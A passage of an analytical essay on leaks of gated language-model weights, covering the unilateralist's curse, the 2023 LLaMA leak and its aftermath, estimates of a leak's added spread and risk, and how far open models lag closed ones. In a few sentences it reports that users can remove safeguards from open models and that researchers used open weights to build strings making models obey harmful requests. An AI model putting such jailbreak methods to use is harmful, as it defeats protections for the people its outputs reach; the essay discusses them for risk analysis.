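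A recipient can also correct for the curse privately, as experienced bidders do when they bid less than they think an item is worth. The recipient assumes that their estimate is the most favourable in the group, works out what publication would then probably be worth, and publishes only if that value is still positive. In one example, where the true value and the errors in the estimates have the same spread, each of two people should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations. With four people the threshold is 1 standard deviation, and it keeps rising as the group grows. Bostrom and colleagues think this correction will usually be infeasible, because people can't calculate like ideal reasoners and can seldom express the value of a real action as a single number.

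Finally, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members keep their own beliefs and defer only in their actions. The group could follow an existing law or custom, or hold a majority vote. Letting the tallest member decide would also remove the curse, though they don't expect groups to adopt that rule. If nobody can organise a vote, each person can imagine one and act only if they think a majority would be in favour. American microbiologists set a precedent for deferring to the group in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following year.

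For a holder of OPT-175B, the imagined vote is probably the most practical of these. It takes no coordination, and a recipient who knew that most others had kept the files private could guess the result. The licence is the obvious existing rule to follow, but its terms left room for argument about sharing. However, it is unclear who should get a vote. A vote among recipients alone would leave out everyone else affected by publication, and recipients may favour access more than the public does, since they all chose to apply for the model.

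### Criticism of the remedies

The best-known objection is that historical examples seem to support acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a set of secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought he shouldn't leak them. An imagined vote among those colleagues would have gone against leaking, though a vote that included the public might not have. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures.

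*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, takes the objection further. It argues that employers, courts, friends and the difficulty of finding better ideas already discourage people from acting alone, so a general rule in favour of conformity would add another obstacle to progress. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) similarly suggests that people may already conform enough by instinct to cancel the curse. Bostrom and colleagues accept that this is possible, and that their principle would make matters worse wherever people are already too timid. Gated models are a mixed case, because contracts and career concerns discourage publication, but machine learning has a strong tradition of sharing code and models, and many researchers admire those who do it.

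Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, agrees with the argument but thinks institutions often already deal with the problem. A chemist who is too optimistic about a new drug can safely pass it to the next stage of testing, because later trials exist to catch the mistake. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he counted future AI, though not the AI of 2016, as all three. Once a model's weights are published, there is no later stage at which anyone could reject them, so they are much closer to his exceptions than to the drug.

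A more technical criticism is that the unilateralist's curse applies only to people who follow their first impression. Another LessWrong essay, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that a recipient's choice matters only if nobody else publishes. If the others would have published on a favourable impression, their silence means that they all had unfavourable ones, and a rational recipient should treat that as evidence against publishing. But if everyone reasons this way and never publishes, silence reveals nothing, and each recipient should go back to trusting their own impression. Recipients can resolve this by publishing only some of the time.

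The essay works this out for 15 people whose impressions are right 75% of the time, when publication is as likely to be good as bad. Each person with a favourable impression should publish with a probability of about 15%. By the essay's formulas, such a group would release a harmful model about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone followed their own impression. They would withhold a beneficial one about 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, so even perfectly rational people do far better if they can consult each other.

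Bostrom and colleagues had already discussed rational agents, and the essay does not dispute their result. It shows that the 59% figure applies to recipients who never ask why nobody else has published. Many academics would ask that question, but a developer with hundreds of recipients needs all of them to ask it.

None of these remedies helps with stolen passwords or unprotected servers, where nobody decides to publish anything. The 2013 paper also briefly suggests building institutions that put fewer people in a position to act alone. A developer can do this by approving fewer recipients, without persuading anyone. If each recipient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the model in a given year, going from 668 recipients to 50 would reduce the yearly chance of a leak from 49% to about 5%, but it would also leave more than 600 laboratories without the model.

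## The LLaMA leak of March 2023

Meta placed the same kind of access restriction on LLaMA, the family of language models that followed OPT-175B, but someone published the weights about a week after the announcement. The leak is unusually well documented, partly because one of the people who spread the files described what he was doing as he did it.

### From the announcement to the torrent

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. *Introducing LLaMA* (Meta, 2023) describes nearly the same access conditions as those for OPT-175B, with researchers approved case by case. But this time Meta required approval for every size, so no one could legitimately get even the smallest LLaMA without it.

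LLaMA was also far more useful than OPT-175B to someone working alone. Its developers had trained fairly small models on much more text than usual. *LLaMA* (2023) reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most tests and could run on a single graphics chip. OPT-175B needed a small cluster, so many more people could potentially use a leaked copy of LLaMA.

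Someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on Friday 3 March, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) instead dates the post to a Thursday evening, Indian time, and gives the username as "llamanon".

A torrent is a small file or link that describes a set of files without containing them. A program uses it to find other people who have the files and downloads different pieces from many of them at once. People who download the files normally also upload pieces to others. There is no central copy, so everyone else could have kept sharing the files even if 4chan had deleted the post or the original uploader had disconnected. The download fails only when the people still connected no longer have all the pieces between them, and anyone who has kept the files can then restart it.

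The torrent also contains a digital fingerprint of each piece, which lets the program reject altered pieces. The fingerprints show that every downloader has the same files, but not that the files are genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked version with the one Meta distributed and told The Verge that they matched.

The link soon spread beyond 4chan. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that someone had submitted a request to add the link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub.

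### The private link and the mirror

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn, started downloading the torrent and found that it would take more than 16 hours. He found a working download link in one of the files that had already arrived. It was the private link Meta had sent to an approved applicant, and whoever made the torrent had apparently included it by accident. The link let him download the weights straight from Meta's servers at about 220 megabytes per second, some twenty times the torrent's speed at the time. Presser announced his discovery on Twitter.

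Meta shut off the link within about two hours. Presser told The Verge a few days later that he had copied everything to a commercial storage service in 90 minutes. Distributing files this large to thousands of people would usually have cost him thousands of dollars, but this service charged nothing for downloads. His announcement of the new copy got more than 140,000 views. He assumed that thousands of people had then downloaded the model, though he had no count.

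The leaked files came to about 235 gigabytes. At two bytes per weight, the four model sizes together should take up about 236 gigabytes, so the leak included the whole family. Meta could stop downloads from its own server almost at once, but the files were already on the torrent network and were soon on Presser's mirror too.

The reasons Presser gave at the time resemble those of the optimistic scientist in the unilateralist's curse. He wanted individual programmers to experiment with the tools that professional researchers had. He accepted that publishing such models might become dangerous within ten years, but thought "we're not there yet". He also considered his own opinion mostly irrelevant, because the torrent was already public and determined people could get the model anyway. Anyone except the first person to publish can make this last argument. It is partly right, but Presser's mirror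 was three or four times faster than the torrent and much easier to use.

Nobody has publicly established who made the torrent. The Center for AI Safety described the leaker in its newsletter as an unknown person who had been given access. That is likely because the download link was private, but an approved applicant could also have forwarded the link to a friend or had it stolen, much as the two people in the UK Biobank case used colleagues' accounts. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the leak's origin, although its records of who received which link should have helped it investigate.

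### Meta's response

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as balancing responsibility and openness. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* that the company would not discontinue its open research practices.

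Meanwhile, Meta was trying to get copies removed. It sent a takedown request to Hugging Face, where users had put up LLaMA pages, and a staff member, osanseviero, posted a notice asking Meta and a page's owner to explain themselves in public. On 20 March a contractor acting for Meta wrote to GitHub about Presser's project. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) identified LLaMA as Meta's property and stated that most of the copies other users had made of the project also infringed Meta's rights. GitHub therefore acted against the whole network of 403 projects.

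That number makes the takedown look more effective than it was. Presser's project was a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere, so the takedown removed 403 copies of the script but did not affect the torrent.

Another project shows how little the notices changed in practice. On 13 March a programmer released tloen (2023), in *Alpaca (Low-Rank Edition)*|

One project's code for adapting LLaMA fetched the weights from an unofficial copy on Hugging Face. A later version of its instructions includes a disclaimer that repeats Meta's notice to GitHub almost word for word, but still names that unofficial copy as an example. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open models are, describes the leaked weights as "in wide circulation".

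### Running LLaMA at home

Many people who tried the leaked model were disappointed with its output at first. Presser traced the problem to the default settings in Meta's code, which made the choice of each word too random and did nothing to discourage repetition. The output improved as soon as he changed them.

Hardware was the other obstacle. At two bytes per weight, the largest LLaMA takes up 130 gigabytes, more than any single graphics card of the time could hold. The usual remedy is quantisation, storing each weight less precisely to save space. At one byte per weight, the model shrinks to 65 gigabytes. By 5 March a user had reported running it this way on one rented card with 80 gigabytes of memory, for $1.50 an hour.

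On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. It used four bits per weight, which reduced the smallest model to about 4 gigabytes. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, described running that model on a laptop the same night and the 13-billion-parameter version the next morning. Within three days other people had the smallest model working on a phone and on a very cheap computer, the Raspberry Pi. These were demonstrations more than useful tools, since the Raspberry Pi took about 10 seconds to produce each fragment of a word and the phone took 26.

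Llama.cpp contained no weights, and an approved researcher could use it with a copy from Meta, so it did not depend on the leak. But the leak let anyone with a laptop try it, which must explain a good part of the excitement.

### Derivatives made under the licence, and others

Several of the best-known models built on LLaMA came from university groups that presented their work as covered by Meta's licence. The first was Alpaca, from Stanford, on 13 March. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023, *Alpaca*) made it by fine-tuning (further training) the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. Generating the examples with one of OpenAI's models cost less than $500, and the training cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, five of the student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. The test was small and the judges had an interest in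 the result, but it suggested that LLaMA could be turned into a usable assistant cheaply.

Taori and colleagues published their data and code but held back the weights while they asked Meta for guidance. On 30 March, a group led from Berkeley went further with Vicuna, which it had fine-tuned from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA for about $300 (LMSYS, *Vicuna*, 2023). To comply with the licence, it released only "delta weights", the difference between each of Vicuna's weights and the corresponding weight in LLaMA. These are useless without LLaMA's own weights, which have to be added to them to produce Vicuna. *Koala*, another Berkeley model, was released in the same way.

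Releasing only a difference file respects the restrictions on the original model, but it keeps the full model from the public only while those restrictions hold. After the leak, anyone could combine the file with LLaMA's weights. In *Koala*, a user called TheBloke describes combining Berkeley's difference file with an unofficial copy of LLaMA and posting the complete result. The full model became public even though the researchers had complied with the licence.

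The code that fetched LLaMA from Hugging Face relied on the leak more directly. It used a method called low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. tloen reported that the training took under five hours on a single consumer graphics card. The project's page eventually listed 15 sets of these additional weights, several labelled with national flags, including those of Brazil, Japan and Thailand. An approved researcher could have made any of them legitimately, and some contributors may have had approval. But anyone who followed the default instructions downloaded a copy that Meta had not authorised.

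### Hate speech and other misuse

The most notorious early use was BasedGPT, a chatbot that the software engineer Alfredo Ortega ran on the chat service Discord. Users asked it to rank ethnic groups from worst to best, and it did. It also defended using a racial slur. But the bot was hardly persuasive, since Vice's *People Used Facebook’s Leaked AI to Create a ‘Based’ Chatbot* found that it could not say who had won the Second World War.

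Vice presented BasedGPT as a product of the leak. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Ortega said that he had downloaded his copy legitimately. If so, the best-known example of misuse did not depend on the leak, because an approved recipient had given several hundred unscreened users access to the model, as Alpa had done with OPT-175B. Meta told Vice that it investigated suspected violations of the licence.

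The evidence that the leak led to misuse is stronger for 4chan. *‘RedPilled AI’* (Siegel, 2023) found that within two weeks of the torrent, users there were sharing setup guides and screenshots of chatbots that produced antisemitic conspiracy theories. Siegel noted that some of them used Character.AI, a public chatbot service, rather than LLaMA. The screenshots do not show how much anyone had modified the model, and LLaMA had few safeguards to remove. Later in 2023, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 578* recorded allegations that people were using LLaMA for chatbots that acted out rape and abuse, but it did not show whether the makers had used the leaked copy.

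Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, was more alarmed and expected a lot of personalised spam and phishing. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time without any documented cases. It is hard to test either view against the leak, because a scam email doesn't show which model wrote it.

### The senators' letter

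On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They accepted that open models could help research and competition, but argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread and had apparently released it without any meaningful assessment of the risk.

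The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to prevent publication. They also asked whether it had considered giving researchers access through an API or inside a restricted environment on Meta's own computers. These were good questions. The senators' main complaint was that a company that sends complete copies of a model to many strangers should plan for one of them to publish it, and this is hard to dismiss.

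The senators' evidence of harm was weaker. Their letter cited Alpaca as an example of abuse, saying that Stanford took it down for giving incorrect and troubling answers. Alpaca was academic work under the licence, and Stanford had taken down only the public demonstration, citing hosting costs as well as inadequate content filters. The senators also complained that LLaMA would write a message posing as someone's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do. That complaint is about the model's lack of safeguards and would apply even if nobody had leaked the model.

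VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed the company's commitment to open science. Some experts told the outlet that the letter threatened open-source AI.

### Llama 2

Six weeks after the letter, on 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 under its more open licence, which also allowed most commercial use. The leak may have pushed Meta towards this decision. It had shown what outside programmers could do with the weights, and it might have made a strict gate around the next model seem futile.

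But Meta had been moving toward open release before the leak. It had let the public download all but the largest version of OPT. On the day of the LLaMA announcement, Zuckerberg wrote that "Meta is committed to this open model of research", as Fortune (2023) reported. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. For weeks after the leak, Meta defended its gate and sent takedown notices, which suggests it had not yet decided to give everyone the files. The leak may have hastened the change, but the order of events cannot show that it did.

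The release of Llama 2 counts against the prediction that the leak would discourage model releases. Presser had expected fewer releases in the long term, and Stella Biderman, who directed the research group EleutherAI, had warned that the leak would damage trust and make releases harder. Yet Meta, which had the most obvious reason to become more cautious, was releasing its models more openly within five months.

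### From one leak to a leak rate

The LLaMA leak shows that a gate of this kind can fail within a week, even when a large company checks the applicants. It is much harder to turn this one case into a probability of failure that a developer could use for another model.

Estimating the risk per recipient from this leak requires knowing how many people had received the model. If Meta had sent out 100 links by 3 March, one leak would suggest a chance of about 1 in 100 per recipient in that first week, compared with 1 in 2,000 if it had sent out 2,000. Meta's announcement didn't give the number, and the senators had to ask for it.

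The LLaMA case is also famous because it leaked. Gated releases that don't leak get little attention, so the cases that come to mind are a biased sample. OPT-175B is the obvious comparison, and Cottier thought it more likely than not that nobody had published its weights by late 2022. Even if these two releases were a fair sample, one leak in two would be statistically compatible with a true leak rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

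The speed of the leak is perhaps more informative. If 668 recipients each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a model in a year, spread evenly over the year, the chance of a leak in any one week would be only about 1.3%. With a 1 in 100 chance each, it would be about 12%. So either LLaMA had many more recipients than that, or they were much less reliable, or the risk was concentrated in the first days, when curiosity was greatest and thousands of people without approval wanted the model. The last explanation seems the most likely, since LLaMA arrived three months after ChatGPT and ran on hardware that hobbyists could afford. If so, a yearly average understates the risk at launch and overstates it later.

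## How much a leak adds to the spread of a model

The LLaMA leak probably put the model on thousands of computers within days. But Meta would have approved some of the people who downloaded it anyway, and by July anyone could download its successor, Llama 2. How much a leak matters depends on what would have happened without it, so even a leak with a very large number of downloads may have changed very little.

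A leak's added diffusion is how much further a model spreads than it would have without the leak. Diffusion has Cottier's broad meaning here, so a different model that does the same job counts as a substitute.

### What goes into the difference

A rough way to estimate added diffusion is to multiply four quantities:

Added use ≈ N × r × u × T

N is the number of new holders, people who get the files through the leak and would not have got them from the developer. Of these, r is the share who can run the model and choose to. Of the people who run it, u is the share who do something no other available model would have let them do. T is the time until anyone can freely download an equally good model.

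Suppose 10,000 strangers download a leaked model, 500 of them run it, and 50 of those use it to do something they could not otherwise have done. If an equally good model comes out two months later, the leak has added two months of use for each of those 50 people, or 100 person-months in total.

This formula is crude because it counts a criminal gang and a curious student equally. It also leaves out what people build. Cottier uses the term "diffusion cascade" for the way datasets, software and smaller models help other groups produce the next large model, and a leaked model can contribute to that too. But the formula shows why download counts mislead, since a leak adds almost nothing if any one of the four quantities is close to zero.

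The time a leak would save the public has varied widely. OpenAI published its description of GPT-3 in May 2020, and according to Rethink Priorities, it took 23 months for an equally good model to become available, even to approved researchers. If someone had leaked GPT-3 at the start, the public would have had a model of that quality about two years earlier. A leak in early 2022 would have saved only a few months.

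### What each of the four acts adds

When one approved university gives converted files to another, N is practically zero. The transfer might raise r a little, because the second university doesn't have to convert the files itself. Its main effect is to create a copy that the developer has no record of, on another server that somebody has to protect. So it adds almost nothing to the model's immediate spread, but makes a later leak slightly more likely.

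A private transfer to an unapproved person adds one holder, who can probably run the model, since they would be unlikely to ask for it otherwise. The transfer can save that person a lot of time even if the developer would eventually have approved them. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GLM-130B*, compared their own large model with OPT-175B, but had to use Meta's published results instead of running the tests themselves because, according to a footnote, applications for access "have not been approved for months". A friend with the files could have given them a copy in a day or two.

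Unilateral publication is the only one of the four acts that immediately makes N very large. How much that matters depends on the other three quantities.

A public service, such as the one Alpa ran, gives no one else a copy of the model. It can still increase use more than either kind of private transfer, because visitors need no hardware or skill. Cottier expected most people to use large models through someone else's service. He also thought that once a model's weights were public, someone would very likely set up a convenient way to use them, so publication will tend to lead to a service.

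### Who could have run OPT-175B

Cottier estimated in 2022 that about 1,000 people (90% interval 200 to 3,000) could be eligible for OPT-175B, and that Meta could approve them all within a year. Meta had approved 668 entities after twelve weeks, so the number of eligible people was probably well above 1,000.

He also estimated that 5,000 people (with a 90% interval from 100 to 45,000) could run BLOOM, a model of about the same size, which BigScience released to everyone in July 2022. He started from the two million computer science graduates in the American workforce and assumed that the rest of the world had as many per head. He then took the top 1% and assumed that 1% of those knew enough machine learning to get BLOOM running in three months of full-time work.

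The first assumption must be too generous, and both 1% figures are guesses. The upper limit comes from BLOOM's download count, about 15,000 a month over roughly three months. This limit is weak because one person can download a model several times, and many people who could run it never try.

One reader thought 5,000 was far too low. The reader had run Galactica-120B, another very large model, with Hugging Face's software in about five hours and for about $10. This is better evidence of the skill needed than Cottier's figure of three months, because the reader had actually run the model. The reader conceded that far fewer people both feel capable of running such a model and want to. Cottier had similarly guessed that only 10 to 1,000 people would ever learn to run BLOOM independently and then use it for something.

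Money was not much of an obstacle either. Cottier calculated that a server with eight Nvidia A100 chips could run BLOOM for $240 a day and produce about 150 million English words in that time. OpenAI would have charged about $4,000 for the same amount from GPT-3. The $240 rate required renting the server for at least three months, which would cost nearly $22,000. But judging by the reader's $10, someone who only wanted to try a model for an afternoon could do so very cheaply.

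These figures should roughly apply to OPT-175B. If all 1,000 eligible researchers were among the 5,000 people who could run such a model, publishing OPT-175B would have made it available to another 4,000 people who could run it. The intervals are so wide that the true number could be anywhere from zero to about 45,000. Cottier's guess about how many people would be interested is probably more useful here, and it suggests that at most about a thousand people would have done anything with a leaked copy.

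### Running a model at scale

A leak saves whoever obtains the model the cost of training it. The more they use the model, the smaller that saving is relative to their total cost. Cottier at first estimated that the largest worthwhile use of a model like GPT-3 would cost about $2.6 million in computing, or 20% of the $13 million needed to develop one from scratch. In February 2023 he withdrew the general claim behind this figure because he now thought that companies used far more computing power to run their most commercially successful models than to develop them.

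By then he had found better evidence. Facebook devoted about 70% of the power capacity of its AI infrastructure to running models, and Google used about 60% of its machine learning energy for the same purpose. He still thought training was the greater barrier, because a developer has to pay for nearly all of it before getting anything useful, whereas someone running a model can start small and expand.

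The correction makes a leak look less valuable to a large company, which would still have to pay most of the total cost. The correction matters little for a small user, who could never have paid for training and needs to run only one copy. Some harmful uses are also cheap. Cottier estimates that using BLOOM to generate text equal to 1% of all Twitter posts for a year would have cost about $160,000. A propaganda agency could easily afford that, and it did not need a leak of OPT-175B because BLOOM was already publicly available.

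### BLOOM and GLM-130B as substitutes

Anyone with 329 gigabytes of disk space could download BLOOM without asking permission. Anyone with an email address could also use it for free through a text box run by Hugging Face. So from July 2022, about two months after Meta announced OPT-175B, people could get a very large language model for almost any ordinary purpose.

BLOOM and OPT-175B were similar in quality, at least on the limited tests available. Cottier found that each averaged about 47% accuracy on the tasks for which BigScience had tested both. But BLOOM was probably weaker in English, which made up only about 30% of its training text. zai-org's *GLM-130B*, the code page for that model, puts BLOOM 7.5 points below OPT-175B on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of an English passage.

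In August 2022, Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI announced GLM-130B, a model for Chinese and English. It was slightly better than GPT-3 on one broad test and ran on much cheaper hardware. Zeng and colleagues compressed it to four bits per weight with almost no loss in quality, so that it fitted on four RTX 3090 gaming cards. A leak of OPT-175B would have mattered even less if people could get GLM-130B as easily as BLOOM.

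The Rethink Priorities summary lists GLM-130B as still requiring approval in one place and as "publicly available for anyone to download" in another. The inconsistency may come from the developers, Zeng and colleagues, who call the weights "publicly accessible". But in a copy of the project's instructions on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, both download links lead to a Google form rather than the files. Jie Tang, who led the project, counts research-use requests from about 1,000 organisations in 70 countries between August 2022 and March 2023. His slides, *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM*, list Google, Microsoft and Facebook among these organisations.

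GLM-130B was therefore closer to a gated release than to an open one, although the instructions give no criteria for approval and the form may have been little more than a registration. Like Meta's terms, GLM-130B Model Team's *The GLM-130B License* is non-transferable, revocable and limited to non-commercial research. It grants a right to "use" the weights but, unlike Meta's licence, does not expressly grant a right to distribute them.

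| Model | Announced | Who could get the weights | Accuracy compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | Applicants approved by Meta | About 2 points worse on average |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | Anyone | About 2 points worse, by Cottier's estimate |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | People who filled in a form | 0.9 points better on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects |

Some research required OPT-175B rather than BLOOM, such as studying a close replica of GPT-3 or comparing the largest OPT model with the smaller ones. But most people who wanted to do this were researchers whom Meta might have approved, so a leak would mainly have saved them a wait. The people most likely to misuse a leaked OPT-175B, such as spammers, needed it less than these researchers did after July 2022. They could use BLOOM instead, and had no reason to care which model wrote their text.

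LLaMA was different because in March 2023 the public had no model as good that ran on such modest hardware. Llama 2 came out four and a half months after the torrent, which is a reasonable estimate of T for the LLaMA leak. The estimate may be too low if the leak sped up Meta's decision to release Llama 2 openly.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, make a similar comparison for harm. They define marginal risk as the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models or older technology, such as web search. A model that gives someone dangerous biological information adds little risk if that information is already on Wikipedia.

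Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing a particular kind of misuse. The analyst first describes the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, and then establishes how large the risk is and how good the defences are without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how easily society could defend against the new risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. They applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, but they add that an incomplete analysis may still have reached the right conclusion.

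They also worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk low for automatically finding software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had other tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt open image models to depict a specific person, the software ran on an ordinary laptop, and there were already documented victims.

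A leak of OPT-175B after July 2022 adds little marginal risk by this test, because BLOOM was already part of the existing risk. But the test can understate the risk from a series of leaks or releases. Each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last open one, so each adds little marginal risk, even if together they add a great deal. An analyst can avoid this by also measuring the added risk against the situation several years earlier.

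Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework covers only known kinds of misuse and does not weigh the risks against the benefits, which they consider significant. People outside the developer can decide how a model should behave, adapt it to neglected languages, and use it on medical or financial records without sending them to another company. Researchers can repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire the models they offer as a service. Some of the authors, including Joelle Pineau of Meta, worked for organisations that release open models, but the group also points out that weights alone are not enough for some research. Studying how a model acquired its biases, for example, requires the training data too.

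A leak provides some of these benefits, but less reliably than an official release. A hobbyist can use a leaked model freely, but a hospital or university will usually avoid one because its lawyers will ask where the files came from. A leak therefore most helps the people who care least about permission, including many harmless enthusiasts and most criminals.

### A release that nobody can undo

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that openly sharing software and AI models had so far done more good than harm. They also thought that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough for the most extreme misuse. But they expected more capable models soon, which might help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. They concluded that developers should not release some of these models openly, at least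 at first.

Part of their reasoning is that users can remove a model's safeguards after its release. A user could remove the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. Retraining can restore abilities that the developer had removed, or add new ones, and the developer cannot see when someone does this on a local copy. A leak can also endanger models that have not leaked. Researchers used the weights of Vicuna and Llama 2 to construct strings of characters that made those models obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on GPT-4 and Claude.

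Seger and colleagues also doubt that openness favours defenders as much in AI as it does in ordinary software. When someone finds a flaw in a program, the maintainers can often fix it quickly, and most users will install the new version. Flaws in AI models take longer to understand, and repairs are often only partial. Even after a repair, a person who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old copy.

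Both groups agree that a developer cannot reverse the publication of weights. Seger and colleagues, who write that "there is no 'undo' function", consider this a strong reason for caution. A developer who keeps a model restricted can still publish it next year, when the risks are clearer, but a leak takes that choice away.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Kapoor and colleagues mostly assess models that existed in early 2024 and ask for evidence of harm, while Seger and colleagues worry about models for which that evidence would come too late. The main question is whether a leaked model can do something seriously dangerous that no freely available model can. OPT-175B almost certainly could not. Whether a restricted model in late 2026 can depends on how far ahead of the open models it is.

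### The gap in late 2026

By most general measures, the best open-weight models are three to five months behind the best proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to match scores that the best proprietary models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months.

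The gap used to be much longer. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in March 2023, until July 2024. They matched GPT-4o, released in May 2024, by December of that year.

The lag is longer on some measures that matter for a leak. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a larger gap in hacking and computer security skills. *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the secret tests may measure the gap more accurately. If so, the averages of three or four months understate the lag.

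These lags give a rough value for T. If the lag is four months and someone leaks the best restricted model on the day of its release, the public gets that level of ability about four months early. If the leak happens ten weeks after release, the public gets it less than two months early. A leak four months after release doesn't give the public general ability any sooner, though it perhaps still gives them that level of hacking ability two or three months early.

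A lag of about four months means a larger gap in capability when models improve quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of task they can complete. The best closed models had been doubling that length every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could. If the doubling time were three months, the same lag would make the ratio about 2.8.

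Open models also already have some of the abilities that people once feared a leak would spread. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3, from the company that helped make GLM-130B, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case of malicious users finding vulnerabilities automatically with open models. The Firefox attacks were a researchers' demonstration, but they make that low estimate of risk look out of date. Attackers can already download GLM-5.3, so a leaked model would add only the abilities it has beyond those of GLM-5.3.

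All of this assumes that companies keep publishing strong models. The lag describes only past releases. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it. If the main developers stopped releasing weights, T would have no obvious limit, and one leaked model could remain the best available to the public for years.

As long as open releases continue, leaks matter most when they happen in the first weeks after a model appears, as LLaMA's did. A developer could therefore remove much of the danger by waiting about four months before sending weights to outside researchers, or longer if the concern is hacking. The researchers would then always be studying a model that is no longer the newest.

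## What a web search can show about a leak

Nobody can assess a leak's effect without knowing that it happened, and the developer may know no more about that than anyone else. In autumn 2022, about six months after Meta announced OPT-175B, Cottier tried to find out whether the model had leaked. He knew of no recipient who had published the weights, but he was only 60% confident that none had.

Cottier's grounds were modest. Little time had passed since the release, and he hadn't heard of a leak. He had also searched DuckDuckGo for "download opt-175b model", and nothing on the first page of results confirmed a leak. He couldn't get a working archive of the results, so he gave a link that runs the search again. The link shows current results, so readers can't check what he saw.

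A search that would probably have missed a leak gives little reassurance when it finds nothing, so a 40% chance of a leak can still be reasonable afterwards.

### How much to conclude from finding nothing

Let L be the probability, before the search, that someone has published the weights. Let s be the search sensitivity, the probability that the search finds a leak if there is one. Suppose also that the search never raises a false alarm. It can then come up empty because there was a leak and it missed it, which has probability L(1 − s), or because there was no leak, which has probability 1 − L. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance of a leak after an empty search:

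P(leak | nothing found) = L(1 − s) / (L(1 − s) + 1 − L)

If half of the models released in the same way leak (L = 50%) and a search finds one third of the leaks (s = one third), then out of 600 models, 300 leak and the search finds 100 of those leaks. It finds nothing for the other 500 models, of which 200 have leaked, so a model still has a 40% chance of having leaked when the search finds nothing.

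That matches Cottier's figure, but he didn't reason this way, and many other pairs of numbers give the same answer. For example, someone would end up at about 40% if they began at 40% and thought the search worthless, or if they began at 90% and thought the search would catch 93% of leaks.

| Chance of a leak before the search | After an empty search that finds a third of leaks | ... that finds 90% | ... that finds 99% |
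|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 40% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 86% | 47% | 8% |

The short time since release affects L. If each of 668 recipients had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the model in a year, the chance of at least one leak within six months would be about 28%. For that chance to reach 40%, leaving the search results aside, each recipient's yearly chance would have to be about 1 in 650. That is close to the rate of takedown notices among UK Biobank's researchers, although many of those notices concerned accidents with much smaller files. So Cottier's figure is not obviously too pessimistic, but it requires each recipient's yearly chance of leaking the model to be somewhat higher than 1 in 1,000.

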